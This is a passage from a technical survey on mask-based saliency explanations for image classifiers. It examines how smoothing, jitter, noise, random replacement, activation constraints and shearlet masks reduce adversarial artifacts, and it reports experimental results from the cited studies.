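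Blurring the enlarged mask helps as much as doubling the cell width. With a standard deviation of 5 pixels, each mask value acts on a weighted neighborhood of roughly 380 pixels instead of 64. The total for a cell well inside the object stays at 0.128, but the typical background total falls from 0.08 to about 0.033, and hardly any background cell has a higher total than the object cell. Using the 28×28 grid without the blur therefore loses much of the protection.

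These figures assume that neighboring background pixels have unrelated signs. If the signs came in patches 8 pixels wide, averaging over an 8×8 cell would cancel nothing, and the grid would have to be coarser. How quickly contributions cancel depends on the network and the image, so this arithmetic cannot determine a grid size for general use.

### Measured effects on soundness

Gupta and colleagues tested the TV penalty and the low-resolution mask by removing or weakening them in their preservation method. By default, the method optimizes a 56×56 mask, enlarges it fourfold, and applies a TV penalty with a weight of 0.01 to the enlarged mask. They averaged the results over 1,000 Imagenette images, using the worst label for each. Completeness again concerns labels the model accepts, and soundness concerns labels it rejects.

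| Version | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Both devices | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Full-resolution mask | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| TV weight reduced to 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Weakening the total-variation (TV) penalty or using a full-resolution mask makes it much easier for the search to find masks that justify wrong labels, and only slightly improves the justification of correct ones. A developer who tuned the mask on the older metrics would have removed the smoothing, because the full-resolution and weak-TV versions both scored better than the default on deletion, insertion, and Dabkowski and Gal's crop metric.

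An experiment on ImageNet with ResNet-18 completely separates the total-variation penalty from the low-resolution mask. It checks only the model's two most probable labels and uses a different floor for small probabilities, so its values cannot be compared with those for Imagenette.

| Version | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither device | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Low-resolution mask only | 0.87 | 0.38 |
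| TV penalty only | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Both devices | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Here the TV penalty accounts for most of the effect, and the coarse grid adds little once the penalty is in place. But a 56×56 grid has cells only 4 pixels wide, and the linear example suggests that such cells average away too little. A 28×28 grid might have done better by itself. Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of completeness as slight, which fits the Imagenette results but not a fall from 0.97 to 0.71.

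The results on CIFAR-10 are less encouraging. In one test, Gupta and colleagues looked for the wrong label that was easiest to justify in each image. Soundness was 0.10 without a TV penalty, which was the lowest value possible given the floor they used. It rose to 0.11 with a weight of 0.01 and 0.19 with a weight of 0.1. For nearly every image, the method could still find a mask that made some wrong label look highly probable. In a slightly different evaluation that considered only the two most probable labels, the largest weight raised soundness from 0.17 to 0.57. The penalty makes a particular wrong label harder to justify, but with ten labels, there is usually still a wrong one that is easy to justify.

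Using both a total-variation penalty and a low-resolution mask does not guarantee a sound method. Fong and Vedaldi's masks also combine the two, and their soundness on Imagenette was only 0.60. Gupta and colleagues got this figure from a public reimplementation that differs slightly from the original. Fong and Vedaldi's method differs from Gupta and colleagues' own in other ways, including what replaces the hidden pixels.

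### Why an unbroken region is harder to abuse

Gupta and colleagues also prove that restricting a mask's shape can produce soundness in a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier chooses between two labels by adding one contribution per input value, and the total favors the correct label by some margin γ. As in the linear example, a mask that may keep any set of values can justify either label.

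Suppose the values are in random order and the mask must keep one unbroken run of them. A run of length L is then a random sample of all the contributions. If L is large, the sample's average is close to the overall average, which favors the correct label, so the run will probably favor it too. The probability that it favors the wrong label shrinks exponentially with γ²L.

That argument covers one run, but a search can try them all. There are at most about d² runs in d input values, so the exponential decrease soon outweighs their number. For an allowed failure probability of δ, a length proportional to log(d/δ)/γ² is enough to ensure that no run of that length justifies the wrong label. The proof assumes that no single input value or weight is unusually large, since one huge contribution could decide the sign of any run containing it.

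The required run can be long when the margin is small. If the 50,000 pixels of the linear example were shuffled, a run of 1,000 would have an expected total of 0.2 and a typical deviation of 0.3, so about a quarter of such runs would favor the wrong class. A run of 25,000 would have an expected total of 5 and a typical deviation of about 1.1, so practically none would. The guarantee then requires a mask that keeps half the image.

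The theorem also does not locate the most important values. After the shuffle, nearly every sufficiently long run justifies the correct label, so a valid run need not contain them. In an unshuffled photograph, contributions from one object lie together and a compact mask can be much smaller, but the proof does not cover that case.

### A coarse grid without a TV penalty

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found Fong and Vedaldi's method very sensitive to its settings. They removed four of them: the TV penalty, the size penalty, the jitter, and the fixed number of steps (300). They kept the 28×28 grid and the blurred replacement.

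Their variant, MP2, starts with the whole image visible. At each step it computes the gradient and fully deletes the two grid cells with the largest values. They adapted this procedure from research on adversarial attacks. MP2 stops when the class probability reaches chance level, which is 0.001 for ImageNet's thousand classes.

Agarwal and Nguyen compared the two methods on 2,000 ImageNet images and 2,000 images from Places365, a collection of scenes. Localization error on ImageNet fell from 29.4% with the original method to 24.4% with MP2. Deletion score improved from 0.165 to 0.153 on ImageNet and from 0.201 to 0.198 on Places365. On these measures, the coarse grid without a TV penalty therefore did at least as well as the original method.

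MP2 changes several things at once, so it does not show that the penalty was useless. In particular, it either keeps or deletes each cell, which rules out the faint patterns that a cubed TV penalty penalizes only lightly. Agarwal and Nguyen did not measure soundness, the one measure on which Gupta and colleagues found a strong benefit from the penalty. Agarwal and Nguyen did find that the maps changed when they replaced the 28×28 grid with one of 56×56 or 112×112, so MP2 still depends on a choice of scale.

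The stopping rule can fail if the mask deletes by blurring. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred each of their 2,000 images entirely, the average confidence in the class was still 0.32. For some images, no blur mask can bring the probability down to chance, so the deleted region can grow until it covers the whole image. Such a mask avoids scattered artifacts but doesn't show which part of the image the classifier relied on.

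### Masks that are smooth by construction

Fong and colleagues criticized the 2017 objective because its three terms measure a drop in class score, an area and the roughness of a boundary, which have no common unit. Different weights therefore give different masks, and the user has no clear way to compare them. In 2019 they fixed the area of the mask in advance and searched only among masks with a guaranteed minimum smoothness.

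Ordinary blurring gives smooth masks, but it also weakens them. After a 5-pixel blur, a single fully deleted 8×8 cell fades the pixel at its center by only about a third. Fong and colleagues therefore replace the weighted average with a maximum:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·m̄(v)

Here m̄ is a small grid of values and k is a bump that equals 1 at its center and decreases smoothly with distance. The formula places a copy of the bump at every grid point, scales it by the value there, and takes the highest copy at each pixel. Where m̄ is 1, m is also 1. They also prove that m never changes faster from pixel to pixel than the bump does. For example, if k drops by at most 0.05 per pixel, neighboring mask values can differ by at most 0.05, so a kept pixel can't be isolated and must be surrounded by a disc of nonzero values about 20 pixels in radius.

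Fong and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the maximum because an exact maximum passes gradients to only one grid point. They also use a strongly weighted term to compare the sorted mask values with a list of zeros followed by ones in the desired proportion. This enforces the area and discourages faint masks, because values such as 0.5 and 0.95 are neither 0 nor 1.

The older penalty also visibly affected the shape of the masks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi compare both methods on the first 60 ImageNet validation images in *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"*. The 2017 masks consistently form one connected region and miss additional objects of the same class, while the newer ones can mark several. Some of the older masks also lie off the object or look speckled despite their regularization. However, the new masks explain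 VGG16 and the old ones explain GoogLeNet, so some of the differences may come from the classifiers.

Later work still looks for better families of smooth masks. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) computes the mask with a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates as input, then smooths the result much as in the 2019 method. Karimzadeh and colleagues find that smooth masks with a value for every pixel can still be diffuse or fragmented. Their single-curve masks prevent scattered artifacts, but the straight line from the center to any point inside the curve must stay inside it. A mask that covers two dogs on opposite sides of a picture must therefore also cover space between them.

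### What smoothing hides

The best-documented drawback of this regularization is that masks can miss small objects. Fong and Vedaldi noticed this with very small objects and attributed it to the size and TV penalties. The blur also contributes, because with their settings a mask has to delete about 3×3 cells, or 24×24 pixels, before the center of the deleted area fades by more than 95%.

In Fong and Vedaldi's pointing game results, on about 20,000 COCO images, the optimized mask's strongest point lay on the object in 37.5% of cases. Sliding a soft-edged blurred circle, 35 pixels wide, over the image without any optimization gave 45.4%. On difficult images, where the object is small and others are present, the figures were 30.6% and 37.5%. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected the deletion game to do well, since it looks for the smallest important part or a misleading association, not whole objects.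 But the circle found the objects more often using the same kind of replacement.

Thin structures are harder to handle because no cell size suits them. Suppose a pole 3 pixels wide runs through the background of the linear example and each of its pixels contributes +0.002. In an 8×8 cell, the pole adds 0.048 and the remaining background typically adds or subtracts 0.063. In a 16×16 cell, the pole adds 0.096 and the background typically adds or subtracts 0.144. Both grow roughly in proportion to the cell's width, so a coarser grid does not make the pole stand out. A mask shaped like the pole would make it stand out, but a grid of squares cannot represent that shape.

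Coarse masks also limit what a user can conclude about parts of an object. Fong and Vedaldi compared mask values at the eyes and feet of animals in 3,558 images and found the eyes more important, on average, in all 76 classes. They averaged the mask over 5×5 pixels around each eye or foot. Since each cell of the coarse mask is 8 pixels wide and the enlarged mask is also blurred, the value at the eye includes much of the face. The result supports their hypothesis that faces matter more than feet, but it cannot show that the eyes themselves matter more.

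The loss of evidence from fine texture is the hardest to detect. If a network recognizes an animal by a fur pattern that repeats every few pixels, a smooth mask can cover the fur but cannot separate the pattern from the animal's outline. The user sees a blob over the body and may assume that the network uses the animal's shape.

Smoothing can also hide how fragile a prediction is. In the linear example, a mask of 16×16 cells correctly shows that the object supplies the net score of 10, but it doesn't show that much larger background contributions cancel out, or that slightly dimming half of the background pixels would change the label. Omitting this makes the map clearer for someone who wants to know where the evidence lies, but someone checking whether the classifier is safe to use would want to know it.

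### The pull toward corners and the choice of strength

A TV penalty also depends on where the mask lies. For the 32×32 block in the table, the penalty is 128 in the middle of the image, 96 against one side, and 64 in a corner, because the formula counts only differences between pixels inside the image. Two masks that lower the class score equally can therefore have different penalties just because of their positions. Treating the pixels beyond the border as kept would give the block the same penalty in all three positions.

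Sagemüller and Verdier observed the effect when they smoothed their masks with a Gaussian filter after every optimization step instead of adding a TV penalty. In one picture of a dog, strong smoothing gathered the mask into a single spot in a corner of the image. The mask still covered enough of the head to keep the label, but its strongest point was misleadingly in front of the nose. They attribute this to lower total variation, since three-quarters of the slope around a blob centered on a corner falls outside the image.

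The pull was strong enough to change their benchmark results. They ran the pointing game on 100 images each from COCO and VOC, both collections of everyday photographs, using masks optimized to preserve the class when applied and remove it when inverted.

| Smoothing | COCO | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| 2-pixel filter | 38.8% | 73.8% |
| 7-pixel filter | 32.5% | 52.4% |
| 7-pixel filter, with values near the border suppressed | 40.6% | 76.4% |

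Suppressing the border more than made up for the loss from stronger smoothing. The correction assumes that important objects lie away from the edges, as they usually do in these photograph collections. But it could hide real evidence in a medical scan with a label printed in the corner.

Sagemüller and Verdier know of no way to tell in advance how smooth a mask must be. A filter that is too weak leaves adversarial patterns, and one that is too strong blurs small features or moves the mask. The 2019 smooth masks also require this choice. Sagemüller and Verdier point out that the method relies on at least five fixed numerical constants, although its developers describe it as free of adjustable settings.

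They propose widening the filter until the cluster of suspiciously high scores disappears, a check that needs no annotated objects. This check worked for their paired paths. For the masks in the table, however, localization steadily worsened as the filter widened, and the check worked only after they suppressed the border.

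## Jitter, noise and random replacement

Smoothing restricts the shape of a mask. Random variation instead changes the conditions under which the mask has to work. At every step of the search, the method might shift the image slightly, add noise to it or choose a new reference image. If ω stands for the random choice, the deletion game becomes

minimize over m: λ‖1 − m‖₁ + E_ω[f_c(x_m,ω)]

where E_ω is the average over all possible choices. The optimizer rarely computes this average exactly. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each step can use one random choice or a few, and the errors tend to cancel over many steps. A mask that works in only one of 16 equally likely configurations gets a sixteenth of the credit that the plain objective would give it.

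### Jitter

Fong and Vedaldi vary the position of the image relative to the mask. Their objective contains the term

E_τ[f_c(Φ(x(·−τ), m))]

Here x(·−τ) is the image shifted by τ pixels, τ is a random whole number from 0 to 3, and Φ is the operation that blends the shifted image with the reference. "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation" argues that an explanation, like any predictor, should generalize, so it should not rely on the details of a single learned mask.

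Suppose a single row of pixels contributes to the score in stripes, with w pixels at +1 each, the next w at −1 each, and so on, and these contributions move with the image when it shifts. Without jitter, a mask can delete exactly the positive stripes and lower the score by 1 per deleted pixel. With jitter, each deleted position in the mask falls on four neighboring pixels in turn, so its average effect is the mean of their contributions.

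| Stripe width in pixels | Average effect at successive mask positions | Share of the drop still available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 everywhere | 0% |
| 2 | 0 everywhere | 0% |
| 4 | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 50% |
| 8 | 1 five times, then 0.5, 0, −0.5, … | 75% |
| 16 | 1 thirteen times, then 0.5, 0, −0.5, … | 87.5% |

Any four neighboring pixels in the narrowest stripes include two positive and two negative ones, so no mask can lower the average score. Wide stripes lose only a little at their edges.

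When the score is a plain sum like this one, jitter has the same average effect as blurring the mask over four pixels. Fong and Vedaldi already blur their enlarged mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and jitter would raise that only to about 5.1. If jitter helps their method noticeably, the benefit must come from the network's nonlinear response. Jitter's separate contribution is unclear, because Agarwal and Nguyen dropped it and three other settings together in MP2, which still localized objects better.

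Jitter matters more for a full-resolution mask without blur. In the linear example, the scattered background mask needs 1,000 pixels to bring the score to zero. If the image shifts by 0 to 3 pixels independently in each direction, every mask position acts on the average of 16 contributions. The smallest background mask then grows to about 1,900 pixels, but masking the object still takes 5,000, so the artifact remains the better solution. Shifts of 0 to 7 pixels would average as much as 8×8 cells do, and the background positions stronger than the object's could no longer bring the score to zero by themselves.

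Jitter may have no effect on evidence that the mask itself introduces. Shifting a uniform sky under a mask changes nothing, so with a constant reference color the mask creates the same edges in every trial. Jitter would therefore not prevent sharp marks like those in the sky around the maypole.

### Noise during the search

At each step, I-GOS combines gradients from several degrees of fading. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, add different random noise at each of these points:

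slope = (1/S) Σ_s ∂f_c(Φ(x + n_s, (s/S)·m)) / ∂m

S is usually 20, and n_s is the noise at point s. The search averages about 13 steps, so it uses roughly 260 noise patterns per mask.

For a linear score, this noise averages to zero and leaves the expected slope unchanged, so the scattered pixels in the linear example would still be the best solution. Noise can help only where the network's response is curved. If a mask works by moving the image into a thin fold of another class's region, and only 5% of the noisy copies land there, the fold contributes only 5% of its full effect to the average.

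Qi and colleagues tested the effect of removing the noise, and separately the TV penalty, from I-GOS. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and the network VGG19.

| Version | Deletion, 224×224 (lower is better) | Insertion, 224×224 (higher is better) | Deletion, 28×28 | Insertion, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0336 | 0.5246 | 0.0899 | 0.5701 |
| No noise | 0.0559 | 0.4194 | 0.0872 | 0.5634 |
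| No TV penalty | 0.0308 | 0.3712 | 0.0841 | 0.5181 |

Noise raises I-GOS's insertion score by 0.105 at full resolution but by less than 0.007 at 28×28. Qi and colleagues conclude that a low-resolution mask already avoids most adversarial patterns. At full resolution, I-GOS without noise scores barely higher on insertion than their run of Fong and Vedaldi's method, which scored 0.4158.

Removing the TV penalty improves the deletion score slightly but makes the insertion score fall sharply, as expected when the optimizer is free to use artifacts. Removing the noise at full resolution makes both scores worse. The noise therefore also seems to help the optimizer find better masks for its own objective, so the gain in insertion may not come entirely from suppressing artifacts.

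In an image of a daddy longlegs, the mask marks the animal's whole legs when noise is used, but only fragments of them when it isn't. Qi and colleagues suggest that breaking up each leg in the image may have been enough to lower the network's confidence. Revealing only the fragments does little to restore that confidence.

The full method still fails sometimes. In one example from Qi and colleagues, the optimization produced an adversarial mask, and the insertion curve stayed flat until nearly every pixel was restored. They report that optimized masks usually work badly when the network gives the class a probability below 0.01 or when its prediction is wrong. The curve was similarly flat when they used I-GOS to explain the false labels of images altered by an ordinary adversarial attack. Almost the entire attacked image had to be visible before the network gave the false label.

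### Random replacement

A fixed replacement makes the mask depend on an arbitrary choice. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran Fong and Vedaldi's method with blur radii of 5, 10 and 30. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the masks tended to become noisier and sparser as the blur grew. This fits the argument that a larger difference between image and reference lets the search change the network's output more strongly. For a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, the masks became smoother and more localized, which suggests that the scattered masks exploited patterns that the robust network responds to less.

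Dabkowski and Gal choose a new reference each time they blend an image while training their mask-predicting network. Half the time it is a copy of the image blurred with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Otherwise it is a random color with Gaussian noise added. They report that varying the reference greatly improved the masks because the network could no longer rely heavily on how the final image would look, but they give no measurements for training without this variation. They also acknowledge that artifacts may still occur and keep a TV penalty. The changing reference may partly explain why their network produced fewer artifacts than masks optimized for single images.

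An unpredictable reference makes it harder for a mask to introduce evidence, because the contrast of an edge that the mask creates depends on x − r. For a full step in the mask over a sky with a brightness of 200, a grey reference of 120 always gives a contrast of 80. If r varies, the contrast is 140 when r is 60, −50 when r is 250, and almost zero when r is a blurred copy of the sky. With brightness drawn evenly from 0 to 255, a pattern that needs darker marks would have the right sign in about 78% of the random-color trials. Since half of all trials use blur instead, the pattern would work in about 39% of trials overall.

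However, a mask with a sharp outline produces the same outline in almost every random-color trial, so a shape that the network recognizes from its contour alone can still count as evidence. A reference with its own content disrupts such shapes more because it adds different edges each time.

Gupta and colleagues use this kind of reference. They keep the selected pixels and fill the rest with a randomly chosen photograph x̄ from the training set. Without the smoothing terms, their objective is

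minimize over m: E_x̄[−log f(m·x + (1 − m)·x̄, a)] + λ‖m‖₁

where f is the probability of label a. They draw 10 photographs at each of 2,000 steps, or 20,000 draws for one mask. The kept pixels have to produce the label even though part of another picture is visible, which is harder than producing it on plain grey.

The logarithm penalizes a very low probability on a single photograph more heavily than an average probability would. Suppose one mask gives the label a probability of 0.9 on nine photographs and 0.001 on the tenth, while another gives 0.6 on all ten. The first has the higher average probability, 0.81 against 0.60, but its average loss is also higher, 0.79 against 0.51, so the search selects the second.

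Gupta and colleagues compared random photographs with grey filling on Imagenette, keeping the same smoothing in both versions.

| Filling during the search | Completeness | Soundness | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Grey | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Completeness improved more than soundness. Both tests, like the insertion test, use a grey canvas, so the masks found with photographs did better on a background not used in finding them. One likely reason is that these tests reveal pixels gradually, and a mask tuned to one exact selection on grey can lose its effect when only part of that selection is visible.

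Random photographs did not remove the need for smoothing in these experiments. With a full-resolution mask or a weaker TV penalty, they gave lower soundness than grey filling with full smoothing. This may be because, when the score is a sum over pixels as in the linear example, averaging over many photographs is equivalent to using their nearly featureless average as one fixed reference. Selected evidence can therefore survive random replacement, even when the replacement varies enough to disrupt edges and textures that the mask creates.

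### Patterns that survive random transformations

Researchers who attack classifiers have tested directly whether an optimizer can find a pattern that works on average over random changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their method Expectation over Transformation. It searches for an altered image x′ that solves

maximize over x′: E_t[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x))]

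where t is a random transformation, y is the false label that the attacker wants, and d measures the visible difference. For the first 1,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, they combined rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, changes in brightness, Gaussian noise and shifts to any position within the frame. They then tested each altered image under 1,000 new transformations. On average, the classifier gave the chosen false label 96.4% of the time and a correct label 0.9% of the time.

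The method also worked on physical objects. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an optimized surface pattern and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labeled it "rifle" in 82 of the photographs.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the same approach against defenses that rely on randomness. One defense randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros in a random position, with about 12,500 possible combinations. Its developers had attacked it with a small, fixed set of these combinations, and the classifier still recognized 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. When they drew new combinations during the search, accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked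 ten times out of ten. Another defense randomly switches off units inside the network. Averaging 10 gradients per step also reduced its accuracy to zero.

These results suggest that a mask can work under random variation without marking real evidence. They also show that the number of variations matters. Jitter of 0 to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically has only 16 configurations, and a mask with 50,176 free values may be able to fit all of them. Reusing a few noise patterns or photographs carries the same risk.

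But the success rates do not carry over to masks. An attacker chooses one change δ, and the transformation moves the image and δ together, so they stay aligned. Jitter breaks that alignment by shifting the image relative to the mask. With random replacement, the change, (1 − m)·(r − x), differs from trial to trial, and the search controls only how strongly it applies to each pixel. The attacker's task is much easier because they can set every color channel freely and keep the change fixed.

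These restrictions do not always prevent artifacts. In the preservation game, Gupta and colleagues searched for a mask using random photographs as replacements and a TV penalty, and the resulting mask made a network label a photograph of a bird "frog".

Athalye and colleagues note that an adversarial perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations. For masks, this may be the main benefit of randomness. An artifact that has to work under more conditions needs more pixels or stronger deletion, so the size penalty makes the optimizer less likely to choose it over real evidence. Replacing every pixel with an independent random value would defeat any attack but also destroy all the evidence, so the variation has to disrupt artifacts while leaving the evidence intact.

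### What randomness hides

Some evidence does depend on exact position. Suppose a network relies on a line 1 pixel wide. With shifts of 0 to 3 pixels across the line, a mask 1 pixel wide covers it in only one of four trials, and a mask must be 4 pixels wide to cover it every time. A pole 3 pixels wide needs a mask 6 pixels wide. The extra 3 pixels hardly matter for an object 71 pixels wide, but for thin structures they make the mask much wider than the evidence, so it may include things next to it.

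Noise can remove evidence that the mask would otherwise mark. If a network identifies an animal partly by a faint texture, strong noise covers the texture, and the network relies more on outline and color. The resulting mask is correct for the noisy pictures but may miss the texture that was decisive in the original. This problem particularly affects the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

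Filling the removed region with random photographs can force the search to keep more of the object. A few pixels may be enough for the model to predict "dog" on a grey background, but not when the filling contains a cat, because the cat raises the score of a competing class. The resulting mask is more dependable, but it no longer shows the smallest region that was sufficient in the original scene.

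Random choices can also make the result differ from run to run. In Fong and Vedaldi's method, the original starting disc strongly biases the search towards one type of explanation, so users often start from a random mask instead. Bansal and colleagues found that the final mask was then sensitive to the random seed, the number that fixes these choices, and that masks for robust classifiers were 1.22 times as consistent as those for ordinary ones.

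The average score over a dataset can be nearly the same for every seed even when the masks for individual pictures differ. In the same experiments, compared with changing the seed, changing the number of optimization steps made the average insertion score vary 74 times as much, and changing the blur radius made it vary 16.6 times as much.

Fixing the seed makes a mask reproducible, but it does not show whether another seed would have given a different explanation. Averaging masks from several seeds can be misleading. In a picture with two dogs, the preservation game might keep one dog in half of the runs and the other in the rest. The average mask would then give both dogs 0.5, which looks like weak evidence from each, although either dog is sufficient by itself.

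## Defenses that keep fine detail

Smoothing and random shifts both blur the outline of a mask, which can obscure very small pieces of evidence. In an eye scan, for example, the diagnosis can depend on a few bleeding capillaries. Several methods therefore let the mask vary freely from pixel to pixel and restrict something else, such as the network's hidden units or the way the method encodes the image.

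### Limiting the response of hidden units

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler et al., 2019) gives the mask a separate value for each color channel. The mask for a 224×224 image then has 150,528 free values, as many as in an ordinary attack. Removed parts turn grey, and the objective has a size penalty but no TV penalty. To prevent artifacts, the method, called FGVis, relies on a single rule that a hidden unit may be no more active on the masked image than it was on the original.

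If h_i(x) is the activation of unit i on the original image and e is the masked image, the rule is

0 ≤ h_i(e) ≤ h_i(x), if h_i(x) ≥ 0

h_i(x) ≤ h_i(e) ≤ 0, otherwise

The defense applies after every nonlinear layer except the final classification layer. Each unit responds to one kind of feature at one position, so the masked image should contain only features that the original image has in the same place.

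Wagner and colleagues could have enforced the bounds by clamping the activations, but that would change the network they want to explain. They leave the forward pass alone and filter the gradients on the way back:

γ_i = γ̄_i · [h_i(e) ≤ max(0, h_i(x))] · [h_i(e) ≥ min(0, h_i(x))]

Here γ̄_i is the gradient that reaches the unit from later layers and γ_i is the gradient it passes on. Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so a unit outside its bounds passes on no gradient.

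The edge-sensitive unit from the earlier example outputs 0 on the flat sky of the original image and 75 when the mask turns the left of its two pixels grey. Because its original output is 0, both of its bounds are 0. While it stays at 0, its own cut at zero passes no gradient, and as soon as it rises above 0, the rule blocks the gradient. Any unit of this kind that outputs 0 on the original image therefore never contributes a gradient to the search.

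To test the defense, Wagner and colleagues searched for evidence of a class that was not in the picture. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.995, and for each one they targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The search began with an entirely grey image and could add any part of the photograph, with the size penalty switched off to make success easier. For a photograph of an agama, a lizard, the target was "limousine". The image stayed grey when the defense was used, but without it the search produced a faint pattern that the network labeled "limousine" with a probability of 1.

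They then repeated the test on a plain black image, with 998 ImageNet classes as targets. A uniform image contains no evidence for a limousine or an iguana, and every edge in the blend must come from the mask. The table gives the share of searches that produced the absent class.

| Network | No defense, either test | Defense, photographs | Defense, black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
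| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two successes on photographs had low confidence, and Wagner and colleagues suspect that those pictures contained some evidence for the class. Targeting the least likely class is a lenient test, though. In their soundness tests, Gupta and colleagues looked for the wrong label that was easiest to justify, which is much harder to defend against.

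### What the clipping rule leaves open

Both absent-class tests add evidence to an empty image, so neither covers the deletion game, which Wagner and colleagues use for most of their pictures and for their benchmark results. This matters because a deletion mask can succeed without activating anything new. Suppose a class score is A − B, where A and B are hidden units with activations of 50 and 40 on the original image, giving a score of 10. A mask that lowers A to 40 and leaves B unchanged reduces the score to 0 while keeping both units within their bounds.

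This is selected evidence, and the rule permits it. The linear example has no hidden units, so the rule has no effect and the search returns the same faint background mask as before.

The defense also makes artifacts harder for the search to find without eliminating them. The forward pass is unchanged, so a mask that makes the network classify the agama as a limousine still exists. Defenses that work by corrupting gradients often fail against attackers, who can compute a better gradient. This is less of a problem here, because the person running the search doesn't want to find the bad mask. But the clipping rule also blocks gradients that would bring a unit back within its bounds, so the finished mask isn't guaranteed to keep every unit within them.

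FGVis does well on the usual benchmark, the deletion score, where lower is better. It scores 0.064 on both ResNet-50 and VGG16, compared with 0.108 and 0.098 for RISE, which averages random masks. But for the reasons given earlier, a low deletion score is not evidence that a mask is free of artifacts.

Masks optimized to preserve the label "school bus" kept the yellow of the bus, while masks for "minivan" kept mostly edges. Wagner and colleagues then swapped the color channels of whole, unmasked photographs. Only 8.3% of the 42 school bus pictures kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the 21 minivan pictures, which confirmed that the classifier depended on color to recognize school buses.

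The other comes from medicine. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to recognize diabetic eye disease and computed deletion masks for 89 retinal photographs in which four experts had marked the lesions. The table compares how often these masks and an older method, which uses coarse activation maps, detected a type of lesion that was present. A detection required 50% overlap with the experts' marks.

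| Lesion type | FGVis | Coarse activation maps |
|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhages | 90.5% | 97.2% |
| Hard exudates | 81.6% | 93.3% |
| Soft exudates | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Small red dots | 86.0% | 50.0% |

The fine masks are worse on the larger lesions and far better on the dots, which cover only a few pixels. Sensitivity does not measure what a mask marks outside the lesions, so the comparison cannot rule out additional artifacts. But it shows that deletion masks with no smoothing can find real evidence that a coarse map misses.

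Some of what FGVis marks seems to come from the network's architecture. The masks for ResNet-50 contain a regular grid, which also appears to a lesser extent outside the object. The masks for VGG16 often highlight pixels along the image border. Earlier researchers had found a similar grid in gradient maps and suspected that it came from ResNet's skip connections, which carry activations past some layers. Wagner and colleagues leave the cause open.

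### Matching the original activations

FGVis limits only how far an activation can rise above its original level. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* also penalizes activations that fall. Its objective for preserving a label includes the term

L_act = Σ_l α_l · d(φ_l(x), φ_l(e))

where φ_l gives the activations of layer l, α_l is the layer's weight, and d is a distance such as the mean squared error. Elliott and colleagues put much the same penalty on their adversarial perturbations.

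In the two-unit example, a preservation mask could raise the score from 10 to 50 by keeping A at 50 and dropping B from 40 to 0. FGVis's bounds would allow this, but a squared penalty would add 40² = 1,600 for B's lost activation. Matching activations therefore discourages some selected evidence as well as introduced evidence, provided that the cancellation happens among the hidden units being compared.

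The rest of the objective has six terms. One aligns the class probabilities for the original and the masked image, and another keeps the top label. Two more penalize the mask's size and its total variation (TV). The fifth, ‖m − m²‖₁, is zero only for masks of zeros and ones. The last requires the label to stay the same when random content replaces the background. Because it includes the TV penalty, the method still uses smoothing.

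Matching also conflicts with the size penalty. A mask that keeps 2% of a picture must lose most of the activity in the early layers, where each unit responds to only a small patch. The developers weight the size penalty heavily, and some of their masks are that small. The mask for an otter keeps only parts of its face and fur, roughly 2% of the pixels, and the mask for a dog keeps about 5%.

The paper's evidence is a set of example pictures explained with ResNet-18. In one, the network labels a wooden toilet seat "paint brush", and the mask marks the decorative print on the seat. In another, it labels a stinkhorn mushroom "goldfish", and the mask marks background along with the mushroom. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't compare results with and without the matching term, so we can't tell how much that term contributes.

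### Masking edges and textures instead of pixels

A pixel mask creates edges because it multiplies the image by a pattern that has edges. Kolek and colleagues avoid this by encoding the image differently before they mask it. Their main method, ShearletX, builds on the idea of a wavelet.

A wavelet is a short ripple with a particular position, size and direction. Its coefficient measures how strongly the image matches that ripple, so it is large where brightness changes sharply and near zero where the image is smooth. The inverse transform recovers the image exactly from the full set of coefficients. In the simplest case, two neighboring pixels with values of 200 and 120 become an average of 160 and a difference coefficient of 40. Halving the coefficient gives 180 and 140, a weaker edge. If both pixels are 200, the coefficient is 0, and multiplying it by a mask value cannot create an edge.

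Ordinary wavelets come in only three directions (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), so describing a long slanted edge takes many of them. Shearlets are elongated ripples that can tilt to many angles, and a few can follow the same edge. ShearletX multiplies each shearlet coefficient by a mask value and plays the preservation game:

maximize over m: E_u[f_c(D⁻¹(m·D(x) + (1 − m)·u))] − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖D⁻¹(m·D(x))‖₁

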